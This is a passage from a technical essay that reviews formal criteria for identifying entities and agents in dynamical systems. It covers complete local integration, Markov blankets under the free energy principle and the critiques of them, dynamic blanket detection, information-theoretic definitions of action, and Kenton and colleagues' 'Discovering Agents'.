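Biehl's first example has two bits, which we can call top and bottom. Each starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and then never changes. Over three steps this gives six variables and four possible trajectories, each with probability 1/4.

One pattern in the trajectory where both bits are always 0 is "top is 0 at steps 1 and 2". Each of its two parts has probability 1/2. The whole pattern also has probability 1/2, because the top bit is 0 at one step exactly when it is 0 at the other. The score is log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 bit.

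The table gives the result for this and other patterns in the same trajectory.

| Pattern (all values 0) | Probability | Cut with the lowest score | CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top at steps 1 and 2 | 1/2 | step 1 from step 2 | 1 bit |
| Top at steps 1 and 3 | 1/2 | step 1 from step 3 | 1 bit |
| Top at all three steps | 1/2 | any one step from the other two | 1 bit |
| Top and bottom at step 1 | 1/4 | top from bottom | 0 |
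| Both bits at all three steps | 1/4 | top from bottom | 0 |

Any pattern that includes both bits scores zero when we cut it between them, so no entity combines the two. That seems right, since the two bits are independent. Each bit forms four entities, one for each of the three pairs of steps and one for all three steps together. The trajectory therefore contains eight entities, each with a score of 1 bit, as do the other three trajectories.

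The second example adds noise. At each step the two bits keep their joint state with probability 0.97, and jump to each of the other three joint states with probability 0.01. All 64 trajectories are now possible, but the four in which nothing changes still have 94% of the total probability. In these four, the original eight entities remain, with scores close to 1 bit. For instance, the top bit keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.98, so the pattern "top is 0 at steps 1 and 2" has probability 0.49 and scores log₂(0.49/0.25), or 0.971 bits, the highest score Biehl finds.

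Some entities now include both bits, and the lowest score is 0.014 bits. One pattern with this score is "both bits are 0 at steps 1 and 2". Its probability is 0.2425, compared with 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401 if the two bits were independent. The probabilities differ slightly because the noise tends to affect both bits or neither. If each bit independently kept its value with probability 0.98, both would do so with probability 0.9604, but here that probability is 0.97.

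The noisy example shows that the definition allows all three features Biehl started from. Some entities have parts in both space and time, one moves from the bottom bit to the top bit and then includes both, and different trajectories have entities in different places. The example also shows that the definition is easy to meet, since two bits that share only a source of disturbance count as one entity. In a history without changes, the original eight entities score more than ten times as high as the others, but all of them count because the definition requires only a score above zero.

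### Skipped steps, overlaps and the size of the search

The pattern "top at steps 1 and 3" is an entity with a gap. It doesn't specify the value at step 2, even though step 1 can affect step 3 only through step 2. Biehl finds such entities counterintuitive and wonders whether they result from the small size of the examples. This seems unlikely, because a pattern of two variables can be split in only one way. Any cell that tends to have the same value at steps 1 and 3 will therefore produce an entity with a gap, however large the system is.

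Overlap between entities is a more serious problem for a judge who wants one candidate. In the first example, the four entities of the top bit are all made from the same three variables, and the definition gives no reason to choose the complete history over a piece of it.

Biehl suggests that the judge could use the parts of a single partition of the trajectory, perhaps the one with the lowest score. Parts of one partition can't overlap. This works in the first example, where the cut between top and bottom scores zero and every finer partition scores higher. The result is two entities without gaps, each the full history of one bit.

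With noise, the two bits are slightly statistically dependent, which is enough to make the remedy fail. In a history without changes, cutting between the two bits now gives a score of about 0.029 bits, while leaving the trajectory whole gives 0. The whole trajectory therefore has the lowest score and is the only entity. It has no environment, so it can't be an agent by Biehl's working definition.

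Computation is another obstacle. Six variables have 203 partitions, ten have 115,975, and a hundred have about 5 × 10¹¹⁵. Three steps of the Game of Life on a seven-by-seven grid, too few for a glider to move far, already involve 147 variables. The deterministic law limits the possible trajectories to 2⁴⁹, but that is still about 560 trillion, and the judge would also have to search the partitions. Biehl concludes that proofs are a more promising way to study the measure than simulations.

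The criterion remains untested on colliding gliders, the case that motivated it. Biehl and colleagues drew the entities in their picture of the collision by hand because they could not compute them. They say that the measure could in principle distinguish a glider that absorbs another from two gliders that produce a third, but that they have not shown this.

### Treating patterns like molecules

Two more recent works approach the problem without this measure. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (2025) develops Beer's approach into a theory of autopoiesis for cellular automata and Euclidean automata, which use continuous space instead of a grid. In *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, Biehl and Virgo (2026) describe a system the way a chemist would describe the contents of a flask, as a collection of molecules that react.

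The judge first chooses which shapes to look for and where. A glider has two shapes, the "rocket" and the "wedge", and each instance found on the grid is a token. Next, the judge lists the transitions that tokens can undergo, such as creation, annihilation and movement. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) had used a similar trio of creation, persistence and destruction to explain how the density of gliders changes after a random start. Finally, the judge says which transitions take place at each update. These transitions must turn the tokens present before the update into those present after it.

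That condition is too easy to meet, because one could always say that every glider is annihilated at every step and new ones are created nearby. Biehl and Virgo therefore prefer descriptions that use as few transitions as possible, and call a description unambiguous if, for every state of the system, there is exactly one way to minimize the transitions.

Gliders pass the test. Suppose a glider can move to any position within its light cone, the region it can affect in one step. Describing a change of position as movement takes one transition, while describing it as annihilation and creation takes two, so the shortest description uses movement wherever possible. It is always clear which glider moved where, because two gliders can't fit into the light cone of one.

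Describing single live cells as moving objects is ambiguous. When a dead cell comes alive, any of its three live neighbours could be the one that "moved" there. The ambiguity disappears if live cells can only stay where they are. This matches how people talk about gliders moving and live cells persisting. Biehl and Virgo speculate that a glider convinces us it is a moving object because its movement can be described unambiguously.

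This approach avoids two of the difficulties with complete local integration. It checks what the law does to each state instead of using probabilities, and it doesn't require a search through partitions. However, the judge has to supply the shapes, so the method can test whether gliders make good moving objects but can't discover them. The choice of shapes and positions can also cause problems. For example, a block looks the same in all eight orientations that the scheme uses for gliders, so it would count as eight tokens. Biehl and Virgo leave this as an open problem.

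How a judge classifies a collision depends on the judge's list of transitions. Suppose two gliders destroy each other and a new one forms several steps later. A judge who allows only creation, annihilation and movement will count two annihilations and one creation. If the judge also tracked the intermediate debris as further shapes and added a transition for merging, the same events might count as a merger. Biehl and Virgo want to add such transitions, but point out that patterns able to merge or reproduce may be more ambiguous than gliders. They also note that no formal way to describe the particle-like and organism-like structures in cellular automata is widely accepted yet.

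## Drawing the boundary with a Markov blanket

Beer looks for the processes that keep a glider going, and Biehl looks for patterns whose parts make one another more probable. Karl Friston's free energy principle instead bases its account of agents on their boundaries. If an agent is separate from its environment, a boundary should lie between the two, and everything the environment does to the agent should pass through it. Friston claims that anything with such a boundary will look as if it had beliefs about the world outside.

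The edge is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside for anyone who knows their values:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

For example, someone who knows both parents' genes learns nothing more about a child's genes from the grandparents' genes. The term "Markov blanket" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it for networks in which arrows show which variables influence which. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and its children's other parents.

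### From a boundary to beliefs

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the variables of a system into four groups and restricts which groups can influence which.

| Group | What its rate of change can depend on |
|---|---|
| External (e) | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active |
| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal |
| Internal (i) | sensory, active, internal |

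The sensory and active variables together form the blanket. In a living cell, the sensory variables might describe the surface, the active ones the protein filaments that support it, and the internal ones the rest of the interior.

Every variable also receives random pushes. Friston assumes that in the long run the system spends a stable share of its time in each state x, which gives each state a probability p(x). By a standard result, the average movement of the system from x is then

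f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ log p(x),

where Γ is the strength of the noise and R is an antisymmetric matrix. The Γ part carries the system toward states it visits often, which offsets the spreading that noise causes. The R part carries it around among equally probable states.

This leads to something odd. The internal and active variables move without regard to the current external state, yet they climb a probability that depends on that state. Friston's solution is to average over the external states. The internal and active variables then climb log p(s, a, i), which involves only the agent's own states. Next, Friston supposes that each internal state stands for a probability distribution over external states, q(e|i), and defines the free energy

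F = −log p(s, a, i) + D[q(e|i) ‖ p(e|s, a, i)].

D measures how far q is from the distribution that an ideal reasoner would hold after learning s, a and i. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Friston argues that the internal and active variables change in ways that reduce F, and that this makes q equal to the ideal distribution. The internal variables will then appear to have inferred what is happening outside by Bayes' rule, and the active variables will appear to keep the system within its usual range of states.

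According to earlier versions of the free energy principle, organisms must minimise free energy or perish. Friston reverses the reasoning, arguing that anything that has a Markov blanket and exists for long enough will appear to minimise free energy.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) extends the argument to every "thing" that can be told apart from other things. It treats the states of a thing as mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, which have still smaller things inside them, and so on without end. The surfaces of a planet and a nerve cell are both blankets, at different scales.

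### The particle soup

Friston's 2013 demonstration was a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" values that vary chaotically. Particles affect each other only within one unit of distance. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract more weakly if their electrochemical values are similar. A randomly chosen third of them cannot influence the electrochemical values of others.

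After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston listed which particles had interacted during the last 256 seconds. He took the eight most densely interconnected particles as the internal ones and applied Pearl's rule to the list to find their blanket. The result looks somewhat like a cell, with the internal particles clustered together, active particles around them and sensory particles further out.

Friston then tested whether the inside carries information about the outside by using the internal particles' electrochemical values to predict the movements of the 82 external particles. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the reversed record. The most predictable particle was the one furthest from the internal particles.

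This shows only that the two sides are synchronised. Friston compares this to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which fell into step through tiny movements of the beam they hung from. We can predict one clock very well from the other, but few people would say that either clock has beliefs, so the case for beliefs has to come from the mathematics.

Another test gives better evidence that the cluster maintains itself. Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical values, but left the physical forces in place. In each case the structure broke up within 512 seconds, whereas an undamaged one kept its shape. The cluster therefore depends on what its parts do to each other. Equal damage to the external particles would show whether it depends on its own parts more than on its surroundings.

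### What the argument needs, and what is left without noise

The argument relies on several assumptions:

- Random fluctuations affect the variables. They follow a bell curve and have no memory.
- The probabilities of the system's states settle into a stationary distribution.
- Coupling is sparse, so that the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket.
- Γ and R are constant, or nearly so.
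- Each variable keeps its label. What is internal now stays internal.

A deterministic law removes the first of these, which removes others too. If the judge knows the starting state, no part of the system carries information about any other, so every division of the system has a Markov blanket, and even the empty set counts as one. If the judge uses long-run frequencies instead, the system may have several stationary distributions to choose from, as the two-bit system does.

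When Γ is zero, the formula for f also reduces to the R term, and log p stays constant along the system's path. The system circles among equally probable states, as a planet does in its orbit. It never moves toward more probable states, the movement Friston interpreted as gathering evidence. Friston treats the noiseless limit as classical mechanics, where the most likely path is the one the law prescribes. A pendulum with friction doesn't avoid the problem, because it comes to rest in a single state and then has no more probable state to move toward.

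In Friston's 2019 account, random fluctuations are states that change too fast to be correlated with the slower ones. A fully deterministic system could therefore look noisy to anyone who describes it coarsely enough. This seems to be the most promising way to apply the principle to such a system, but the blanket would then be a feature of the coarse description, and someone who tracked every molecule might not find one.

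### Two conditions under one name

So far, "blanket" has meant both the restrictions in the table and the conditional independence in the equation. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) prove in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither implies the other. Their counterexamples are linear systems with Gaussian noise, but systems of bits are enough to show why.

In the two-bit system, M and E are statistically independent at every step if all four states are equally likely, so the equation holds with no variables between them, although each bit directly influences the other. If only the three cycle states are possible, M and E are no longer independent, even though the law is the same.

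For the opposite case, let a bit B be a fresh coin toss at every step, and let M and E both copy its previous value. M and E never influence each other, so the restrictions hold. But M and E are always equal because they copy the same earlier toss, and the present value of B is independent of that toss.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accept the point. They reply that the principle was only meant for systems that meet both conditions, and concede that early versions did not say so. They also accept that Pearl's rule about parents and children does not apply directly to the influences in a dynamical system. This is a problem for the soup because Friston used that rule to find its blanket.

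To see how many systems meet both conditions, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the simplest candidates, noisy linear systems whose variables influence each other weakly. The inside and the outside are independent given the blanket if only the largest effects are counted, but usually not once the next largest are included. A dependence appears whenever the same blanket variable drives both sides, as B does in the coin example. It vanishes only if the strengths of the influences happen to cancel or the influences follow a special layout, such as a one-way circle.

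Friston's argument also requires that R not link certain groups of variables. Aguilera and colleagues find that, in the version where R links none of the four groups, influences between groups must be symmetric, so that each group affects its neighbour as strongly as the neighbour affects it. Some connections also disappear, leaving the groups in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. Biehl and colleagues derive the same chain from a closely related assumption, and question whether the names still make sense when "sensory" variables no longer directly affect the inside and "active" ones no longer directly affect the outside.

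Friston and colleagues reply that chains may be common in systems with short-range forces, and that a more general version of the principle lets R link external variables with sensory ones and active variables with internal ones. Aguilera and colleagues find similar problems in that version. The symmetry is especially awkward for a theory of agents, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an asymmetry between agent and environment.

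### Whether the inside has beliefs

Biehl and colleagues show that Friston's 2013 argument fails even for a system that meets both conditions, because there may be no q(e|i) that makes the free energy formula describe the system's movement. Letting q depend on the blanket as well always makes the formula work, but then the "belief" no longer depends on the internal state alone.

Even where a suitable q exists, it may be a bad belief. Friston inferred from the equations that D does not change as the internal and active variables move, and concluded that D must be at its minimum of zero. That conclusion does not follow, because D could be constant at any value, and Biehl and colleagues give an example in which it can be arbitrarily large.

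Friston and colleagues say that the size of D doesn't matter. If D is roughly the same everywhere, subtracting it leaves the slopes unchanged, so the system moves in the same way. They admit that nothing guarantees D is this uniform. Their answer works for predicting movement, but it doesn't address the objection, which was about accuracy. A map can show the correct distances between towns while placing every town 50 miles too far north.

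They also point out that later versions of the principle instead attach beliefs to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket. The inference then appears only on average, much as neuroscientists average many recordings to see how a brain responds to a sound. This avoids the counterexamples. But the average is computed from the blanket, so, as Biehl and colleagues observe, it is unclear why we should attribute the beliefs to the inside and not to the blanket.

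Aguilera and colleagues doubt that such averages reveal much about what a system does. Animals in a population may, on average, behave in ways that maximise the number of their descendants, but this helps little in predicting what one animal will do next, since that depends on its own history. In the linear systems they studied, the average movement for a given blanket state differs from the movement of the average state. Under weak coupling, the two agree only if there is no noise, as in a deterministic system, and the agent observes the environment without affecting it. Such a system also soon settles into a single state and stays there.

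Friston and colleagues illustrate their position with a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is the external state, the mercury's temperature is the sensory state, its volume is the active state and the height of the column is the internal state. They consider it legitimate to describe the thermometer either as responding to physical forces or as inferring the air temperature. Talking this way may be harmless, but identifying which parts of a system are agents requires a criterion that can rule out thermometers.

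### A statistical tool or a physical boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection, that the principle rests on a confusion between a statistical tool and a physical boundary. Pearl's blanket helps a modeller decide which variables to ignore, whereas a cell membrane exists whether or not anyone models it.

In the literature on the free-energy principle, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* concludes that Markov blankets are necessary for life, and *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition* likens their role to that of a cell wall. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* more modestly describes a blanket as something we stipulate to mark off a system from its surroundings.

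The two-bit system supports the objection, since whether M and E are independent depends on the choice of weights. A membrane's existence does not depend on a judge's opinion about starting states. The modest version avoids this difficulty, but it leaves the judge to decide what to mark off.

Defenders can reply that the principle was never meant to be a test. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. The principle is a mathematical description of things that meet a certain definition, so no observation could refute it. Observation could only show that a particular class of things, such as bacteria, does not meet the definition.

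### Letting the blanket move

Fixed labels are a serious limitation. Friston said in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket because its molecules change constantly. Gliders have the same problem.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, drop the fixed labels. They also define blankets over whole histories instead of single moments, which resolves the coin example because someone who knows every past value of B also knows M and E. Although they defend the principle, they agree with its critics that blankets in the stationary distribution are rare, even in systems where the inside and the outside interact only through a boundary.

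But there are far too many blankets. In a one-dimensional cellular automaton, the blanket of a cell at one step consists of the three cells that determined it, the three it helps determine, and the four other cells that help determine those three. This depends only on which cells determine which and needs no noise, so it holds for both a glider and empty space. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a rule, which isn't part of the free energy principle, to prefer the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system.

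Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each small element of a system as object, boundary or environment, and these labels can change over time. An element must become part of the boundary before it can move between object and environment. At the same time, the algorithm fits a few large-scale variables that summarise each group's behaviour. Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times from different starting points and keep the result with the best score for fit and simplicity.

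They tried the new algorithm on four simulations. In Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls, an older method with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labels whichever balls are swinging as the object and the resting ones as the environment, with a boundary that exists only briefly, around collisions. Its next most common labeling treats the resting balls as the boundary, a ball swinging on one side as the object, and a ball swinging on the other side as the environment. Both labelings match ways people see the toy, but they identify different objects.

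The burning fuse is the most impressive case. After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labels the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and it follows the flame along the fuse until the flame goes out. In some runs it labels the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but these runs get lower scores. Oddly, the variable that tracks the flame's position belongs to the environment, while the flame's internal variable mostly tracks the release of heat.

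In the Lorenz attractor, a single point moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labels the point "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. These labels summarize the motion sensibly, but a single point has no inside, so they can't distinguish an entity from its surroundings in the usual sense.

In the last simulation, a cloud of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grows rotating arms. The algorithm is allowed up to eleven objects and finds five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The simple membrane seems to become the complex one, and the loose nucleus seems to become the tight one. If so, the algorithm has sorted matter into kinds without identifying each changing structure as a single object. Moving labels help with entities that travel,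 but this result suggests they don't settle the identity questions Biehl raised about collisions.

Beck and Ramstead consider a label good if it makes the data easier to predict and compress, and they do not claim that their objects have any special metaphysical status. They thus largely concede the point about tools and boundaries. The answer therefore also depends on what the modeller measures and which models the algorithm is allowed to use, such as the linear ones in these tests.

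*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) uses related ideas to try to connect the free energy principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Biehl and Virgo list Beck and Ramstead's algorithm among the methods that identify individuals without describing them as reacting molecules.

The most useful thing a blanket provides for finding agents may be a record of an object's inputs and outputs. Beck and Ramstead can use the probabilities of the boundary's histories to calculate the object's policy, which is how its outputs depend on its earlier inputs. Two objects with the same boundary statistics count as the same type, whatever is inside them. But the object's outputs are the environment's inputs, so the same calculation gives the environment a policy too, and the blanket does not show which side is acting.

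## Testing whether the entity acts

A boundary alone doesn't show whether the entity or its environment is acting. Biehl and Polani propose a test to distinguish the two. The difficulty is that a pattern specifies what an entity is at every step of its existence, including the results of whatever it did, so nothing about the entity remains open. To find out whether the entity acts, they check at each step whether another entity could have been in its place and then continued differently.

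### The definition

Suppose an entity x exists at steps t and t + 1 of a history with positive probability. It acts at step t if there is an entity y, also present at both steps, that meets four conditions:

1. y occurs in a different history, which also has positive probability.
2. At step t, x and y occupy the same cells.
3. At step t, every other cell has the same value in both histories.
4. At step t + 1, x and y differ.

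Biehl and Polani call what y does next a co-action. The conditions are symmetric in x and y, so y also acts in its own history if x acts in its history.

Condition 3 is the main reason the definition captures unpredictability for every observer inside the system without defining what an observer is. An observer who is inside the system but outside the entity consists of environment cells, and so do the observer's memories and instruments. If all of these cells have the same values in both histories, the observer cannot know whether x or y is there, and so cannot predict which next step will follow. Even if the observer saw a difference between them earlier, no trace of it is left.

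Biehl links action to unpredictability partly for historical reasons. Romans attributed lightning to the gods, a belief Lucretius was already criticising in the first century BC. Now that physicists can explain lightning, hardly anyone considers it an act. Biehl suggests that we still attribute actions to brains because they are hidden and extremely complicated, and that someone who could follow a whole brain in detail would see nothing more special than a falling apple. If so, whether people call an event an action depends on how much they can see and work out. The four conditions, by contrast, pick out events that would count as actions for any observer inside the system, however capable.

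Biehl argues that a second history matters, even though nobody has ever experienced two, because an observer who can't tell x from y has to prepare for both next steps. The alternative therefore affects how the observer models the world. This explains why the concept of action is useful, but it doesn't show that the other history is possible, because an observer who wrongly believed in it would prepare in the same way.

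The definition is deliberately weak, so an action doesn't have to serve a purpose or affect anything outside the entity. For example, Biehl's system of two bits that never change has one history in which both bits are 0 and another in which only the top bit is 1. The bottom bit, which is the top bit's environment, is the same in both histories, but the top bit's value at the next step differs. The top bit therefore acts just by keeping its value, even though it never affects the bottom bit.

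That is an action in value, because the two entities still occupy the same cells at step t + 1 and differ only in their values. If they occupy different cells then, Biehl and Polani call it an action in extent. An agent that always has the same variable M can act only in value. Moving or growing requires actions in extent.

### Whether a glider acts

Biehl and Polani want their definition to apply to gliders. They don't work out an example, but one is easy to do by hand.

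The glider from the earlier Game of Life example has three live cells in its bottom row and travels down and to the right. If we move the middle cell of that row up into the centre of the square, we get another glider, which travels up and to the right. Beer's analysis counts the dead cells that touch a glider's live cells as part of the glider, which makes 22 cells in all. These two gliders occupy the same 22 cells.

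If every starting state is possible, the first three conditions hold when each of the two gliders is alone on a grid. One step later the gliders occupy different cells, so the fourth condition holds too. The glider therefore acts, and its action is to go down instead of up. Every phase of the glider's cycle has one such partner, so a glider on an otherwise empty grid acts at every step.

Whether a glider acts depends on which dead cells the judge counts as part of it. If the judge counts only the five live cells, any other glider in those cells would also have all of them alive. With the same environment, the two grids would be identical and the law would give both the same next state, so this glider never acts. Two judges can therefore agree about where every glider is and where it goes but disagree about whether gliders act, because one of them includes a layer of dead cells.

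Biehl and Polani also mention a stricter version, in which x and y must occupy the same cells in the same environment for several steps before the action. Requiring even one extra step rules out the glider's actions, because one of the two gliders came from above and the other from below, so they occupied different cells one step earlier.

### Actions and non-heteronomy

The definition is simpler in the perception-action loop, where the agent is a variable M and the environment is a variable E. Biehl and Polani treat each complete history of M as an entity. These entities all occupy the same cells, so condition 2 always holds. The other conditions require only that some value of E be compatible with two different next values of M.

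This is exactly what makes H(M′|E) greater than zero. We can write it as an average over the values e of the environment:

H(M′|E) = Σ p(e) H(M′|E = e).

No term in the sum for H(M′|E) is negative. If M acts when the environment is e, then e has positive probability and M has at least two possible next values, so the term for e is positive. If M never acts, each value of E that can occur allows only one value of M′, so every term is zero. Therefore, M acts at a given step in at least one history exactly when H(M′|E) is positive at that step. With n possible next values, H(M′|E) is at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit when M has two values.

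Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues had already used this kind of quantity in *Autonomy* (2008) as part of a measure of a system's autonomy. They called the quantity non-heteronomy, meaning that the environment does not determine what the system does.

In the two-bit system, M′ = M XOR E and E′ = M. If all four states are possible, M can be 0 or 1 for either value of E. With E fixed, these two values of M lead to different values of M′, so M acts at every step in every history, even the one that stays at (0, 0).

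If only the three cycle states are possible, M acts at two of every three steps. It does not act in (1, 0), because no other possible state has the same environment. It acts in the other two states because they share an environment but lead to different values of M′.

The test also distinguishes M from E, which the Cartesian frame for this system could not do. M can act, but E never does, because E always takes M's previous value and H(E′|M) is therefore zero for any set of possible starting states.

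### An environment that remembers

An observer in the two-bit environment has only one bit, the present value of E, and cannot keep a record. Bertschinger and colleagues instead use the environment's whole history, and Biehl and Polani's stricter version uses its history over a chosen number of steps. Including the history matters a great deal for M.

Write M_t and E_t for the values at step t. E copies M, so E_t = M_{t−1}. After the first step, therefore,

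M_t = M_{t−1} XOR E_{t−1} = E_t XOR E_{t−1}.

Anyone who knows the present and previous values of E can work out M. They can also predict its next value:

M_{t+1} = M_t XOR E_t = E_{t−1}.

For every starting state, M's next value is the value that E had one step ago, so the judge's choice of ensemble makes no difference. An observer in the environment with a one-step memory can predict M perfectly, and all of M's actions disappear except possibly one at the first step, when there is no previous value to remember.

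We can also build the memory into the system by adding a third bit, N, that copies E. M and E follow the same rules as before, so N affects neither of them, but the environment now consists of E and N together. Even under the original definition, M now performs no actions from the second step on, although it did before we added N.

The bit that never changes gives the opposite result. It has no effect on its environment, so even a complete record of the environment's past cannot reveal its value, and the stricter test still counts it as "acting". In a deterministic system, this test detects an internal state that is not yet recorded in the environment, which is quite different from what most people mean by acting.

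Bertschinger and colleagues suggest that if a system cannot influence its environment, it makes sense to discount whatever the environment's history can predict. But if the system fully controls its environment, that history partly reflects what the system has done, so discounting it removes the system's own contribution. In that case they recommend ignoring the environment and measuring how well the system's present state predicts its next one.

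For the two-bit system these measures give very different answers:

| Measure, after the first step | All four states equally likely | Three cycle states equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about M′ given E | 1 bit | 0.67 bits |
| Uncertainty about M′ given E and the previous E | 0 | 0 |
| Information that M alone gives about M′ | 0 | 0.25 bits |

M determines E completely, which supports the last row. When all four states are equally likely, however, knowing M alone does not help predict M′, because XOR with an evenly distributed E makes both outcomes equally likely. Knowing E alone does not help either, although M and E together determine M′. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) calls this situation synergistic and gives XOR as the standard example. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that here we cannot attribute the effect to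 the system or the environment alone.

When system and environment influence each other, they propose defining a "causal" measure of autonomy from knowledge of the interactions. Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that such measures use interventions instead of observed frequencies. If we set M and E by hand to all four combinations equally often, H(M′|E) is 1 bit, whatever state the system started in. But these combinations include states that a system on the cycle, or at rest, could never reach by itself.

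### Random events and a troubling case

If the law includes chance, a bit that takes a fresh random value at every step meets the definition of an entity that acts. Biehl and Polani don't want to count such events as actions, and they rely on other parts of the definition of an agent to exclude them.

Bertschinger and colleagues' measure deals with this directly. In the form that Albantakis gives, autonomy is

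H(M′ | past of E) − H(M′ | M, past of E).

The first term is non-heteronomy. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the system's own state. For a fair coin toss, both terms are 1 bit, so the autonomy is zero. If the law is deterministic and M and the recorded environment make up the whole system, the second term is always zero and autonomy equals non-heteronomy. The objection about random events therefore applies only to laws that involve chance.

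Biehl considered a similar requirement, that an outside observer who can see the whole system be able to predict the action. Biehl chose to rely on the criterion for entities instead. If every part of an entity must make every other part more probable, a value that is independent of everything else cannot belong to a larger entity.

One of Biehl's examples casts doubt on this plan. In the noisy version of the system with two constant bits, the pair jumps to a different joint state with probability 0.03 at each step. Biehl found two entities in this system that are identical at the first step and have identical environments. At the next step, one occupies the bottom bit and the other the top bit. They meet all four conditions, so each performs an action in extent. But the whole system starts in the same state in both histories, so only the noise can explain the difference between them.

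Biehl considers four responses and finds problems with all of them:

- The definition of action could also require that what the entity is now helps to determine what it is next. But if actions already connect an entity's successive steps, it is unclear why we need a separate criterion for entities.
- The criterion for entities may be too weak. This would be surprising, because it already tests every way of dividing a pattern.
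- The action may not be random when we consider the entity's whole history. The criterion evaluates all the steps together, so it may link them in ways that are hard to see from one step to the next.
- The event could count as an action of something that isn't an agent, because random changes are unlikely to serve a goal. This means accepting random events as actions after all, against the original motivation.

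The first response seems best to me because it addresses the example's flaw, which is that the entity's state contributes nothing to the difference.

 It also costs little under a deterministic law, where the present state of the whole system already fixes the next one.

Noise cannot produce such a case in a deterministic system, but overlapping entities can. Suppose a Game of Life grid starts with a block, a square of four live cells that never changes. In a second history, the grid also starts with a lone live cell far away, which dies at once, so the two histories are identical from step 1 on. Suppose also that the judge counts two patterns as entities, both of which are the whole block at step 1, but from step 2 one includes the whole block and the other only its left half. By the four conditions, each acts at step 1, although the grids are the same and the only difference is which cells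 the judge assigns to each entity. Biehl notes that the definition allows entities to be identical at one step and different at the next, and leaves open whether to forbid this.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This test does not depend on what anyone can predict. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it counts as an agent.

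Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

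Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten. Going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will switch. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice sends it the wrong way three times in four. If both change, going right is best again. A mouse that adjusts to these changes is choosing a direction because of where it leads.

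The experiment has to give the mouse a chance to learn. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intervention. One changes how a variable works, such as how slippery the ice is, and lasts over many trials. The other sets a variable in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning. Only the first kind can reveal adaptation, so a mouse that behaves as before after an unannounced change in one trial has not failed the test.

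To find agents in a larger system, the experimenter changes how one variable works while holding the others fixed, and records which variables' rules change in response. A variable counts as a decision if its rule responds to a change in some outcome, even when that outcome has no further effects, and stops responding once the decision no longer affects anything. The mouse's choice counts as a decision because the mouse follows the cheese but would have no reason to if its choice made no difference to where it went. In a chain where X affects Y and Y affects Z, and no rule responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents.

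Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes and that only decisions have rules that respond in the way just described. The second of these excludes false positives in advance, so the theorem cannot show that everything with adaptive rules is an agent, and that claim has to rest on the definition.

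Under the definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because its rule does not adapt when its actions have a different effect. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, so it switches the heater on. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room instead, the thermostat still switches it on and leaves it on as the room gets colder.

But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards, as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy is generally not an agent once it is frozen.

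They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it makes it harder for a judge to locate an agent in space and time, because the thing that passes the test includes designers who may have died years before anyone switched the thermostat on. Probably none of the criteria for entities would group those designers with the thermostat.

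Suppose a thermostat reverses its own switch whenever the room has moved away from the set temperature for ten minutes. It adapts to the altered heater without its designers' help, so it seems to be an agent by itself. But an engineer could also describe it with one fixed rule that gives the switch position for every possible record of past temperatures. Whether the thermostat adapts its policy or follows a fixed one depends on where we draw the line between acting and learning. In a deterministic system all learning follows a fixed rule, so the physical laws don't determine where to draw that line.

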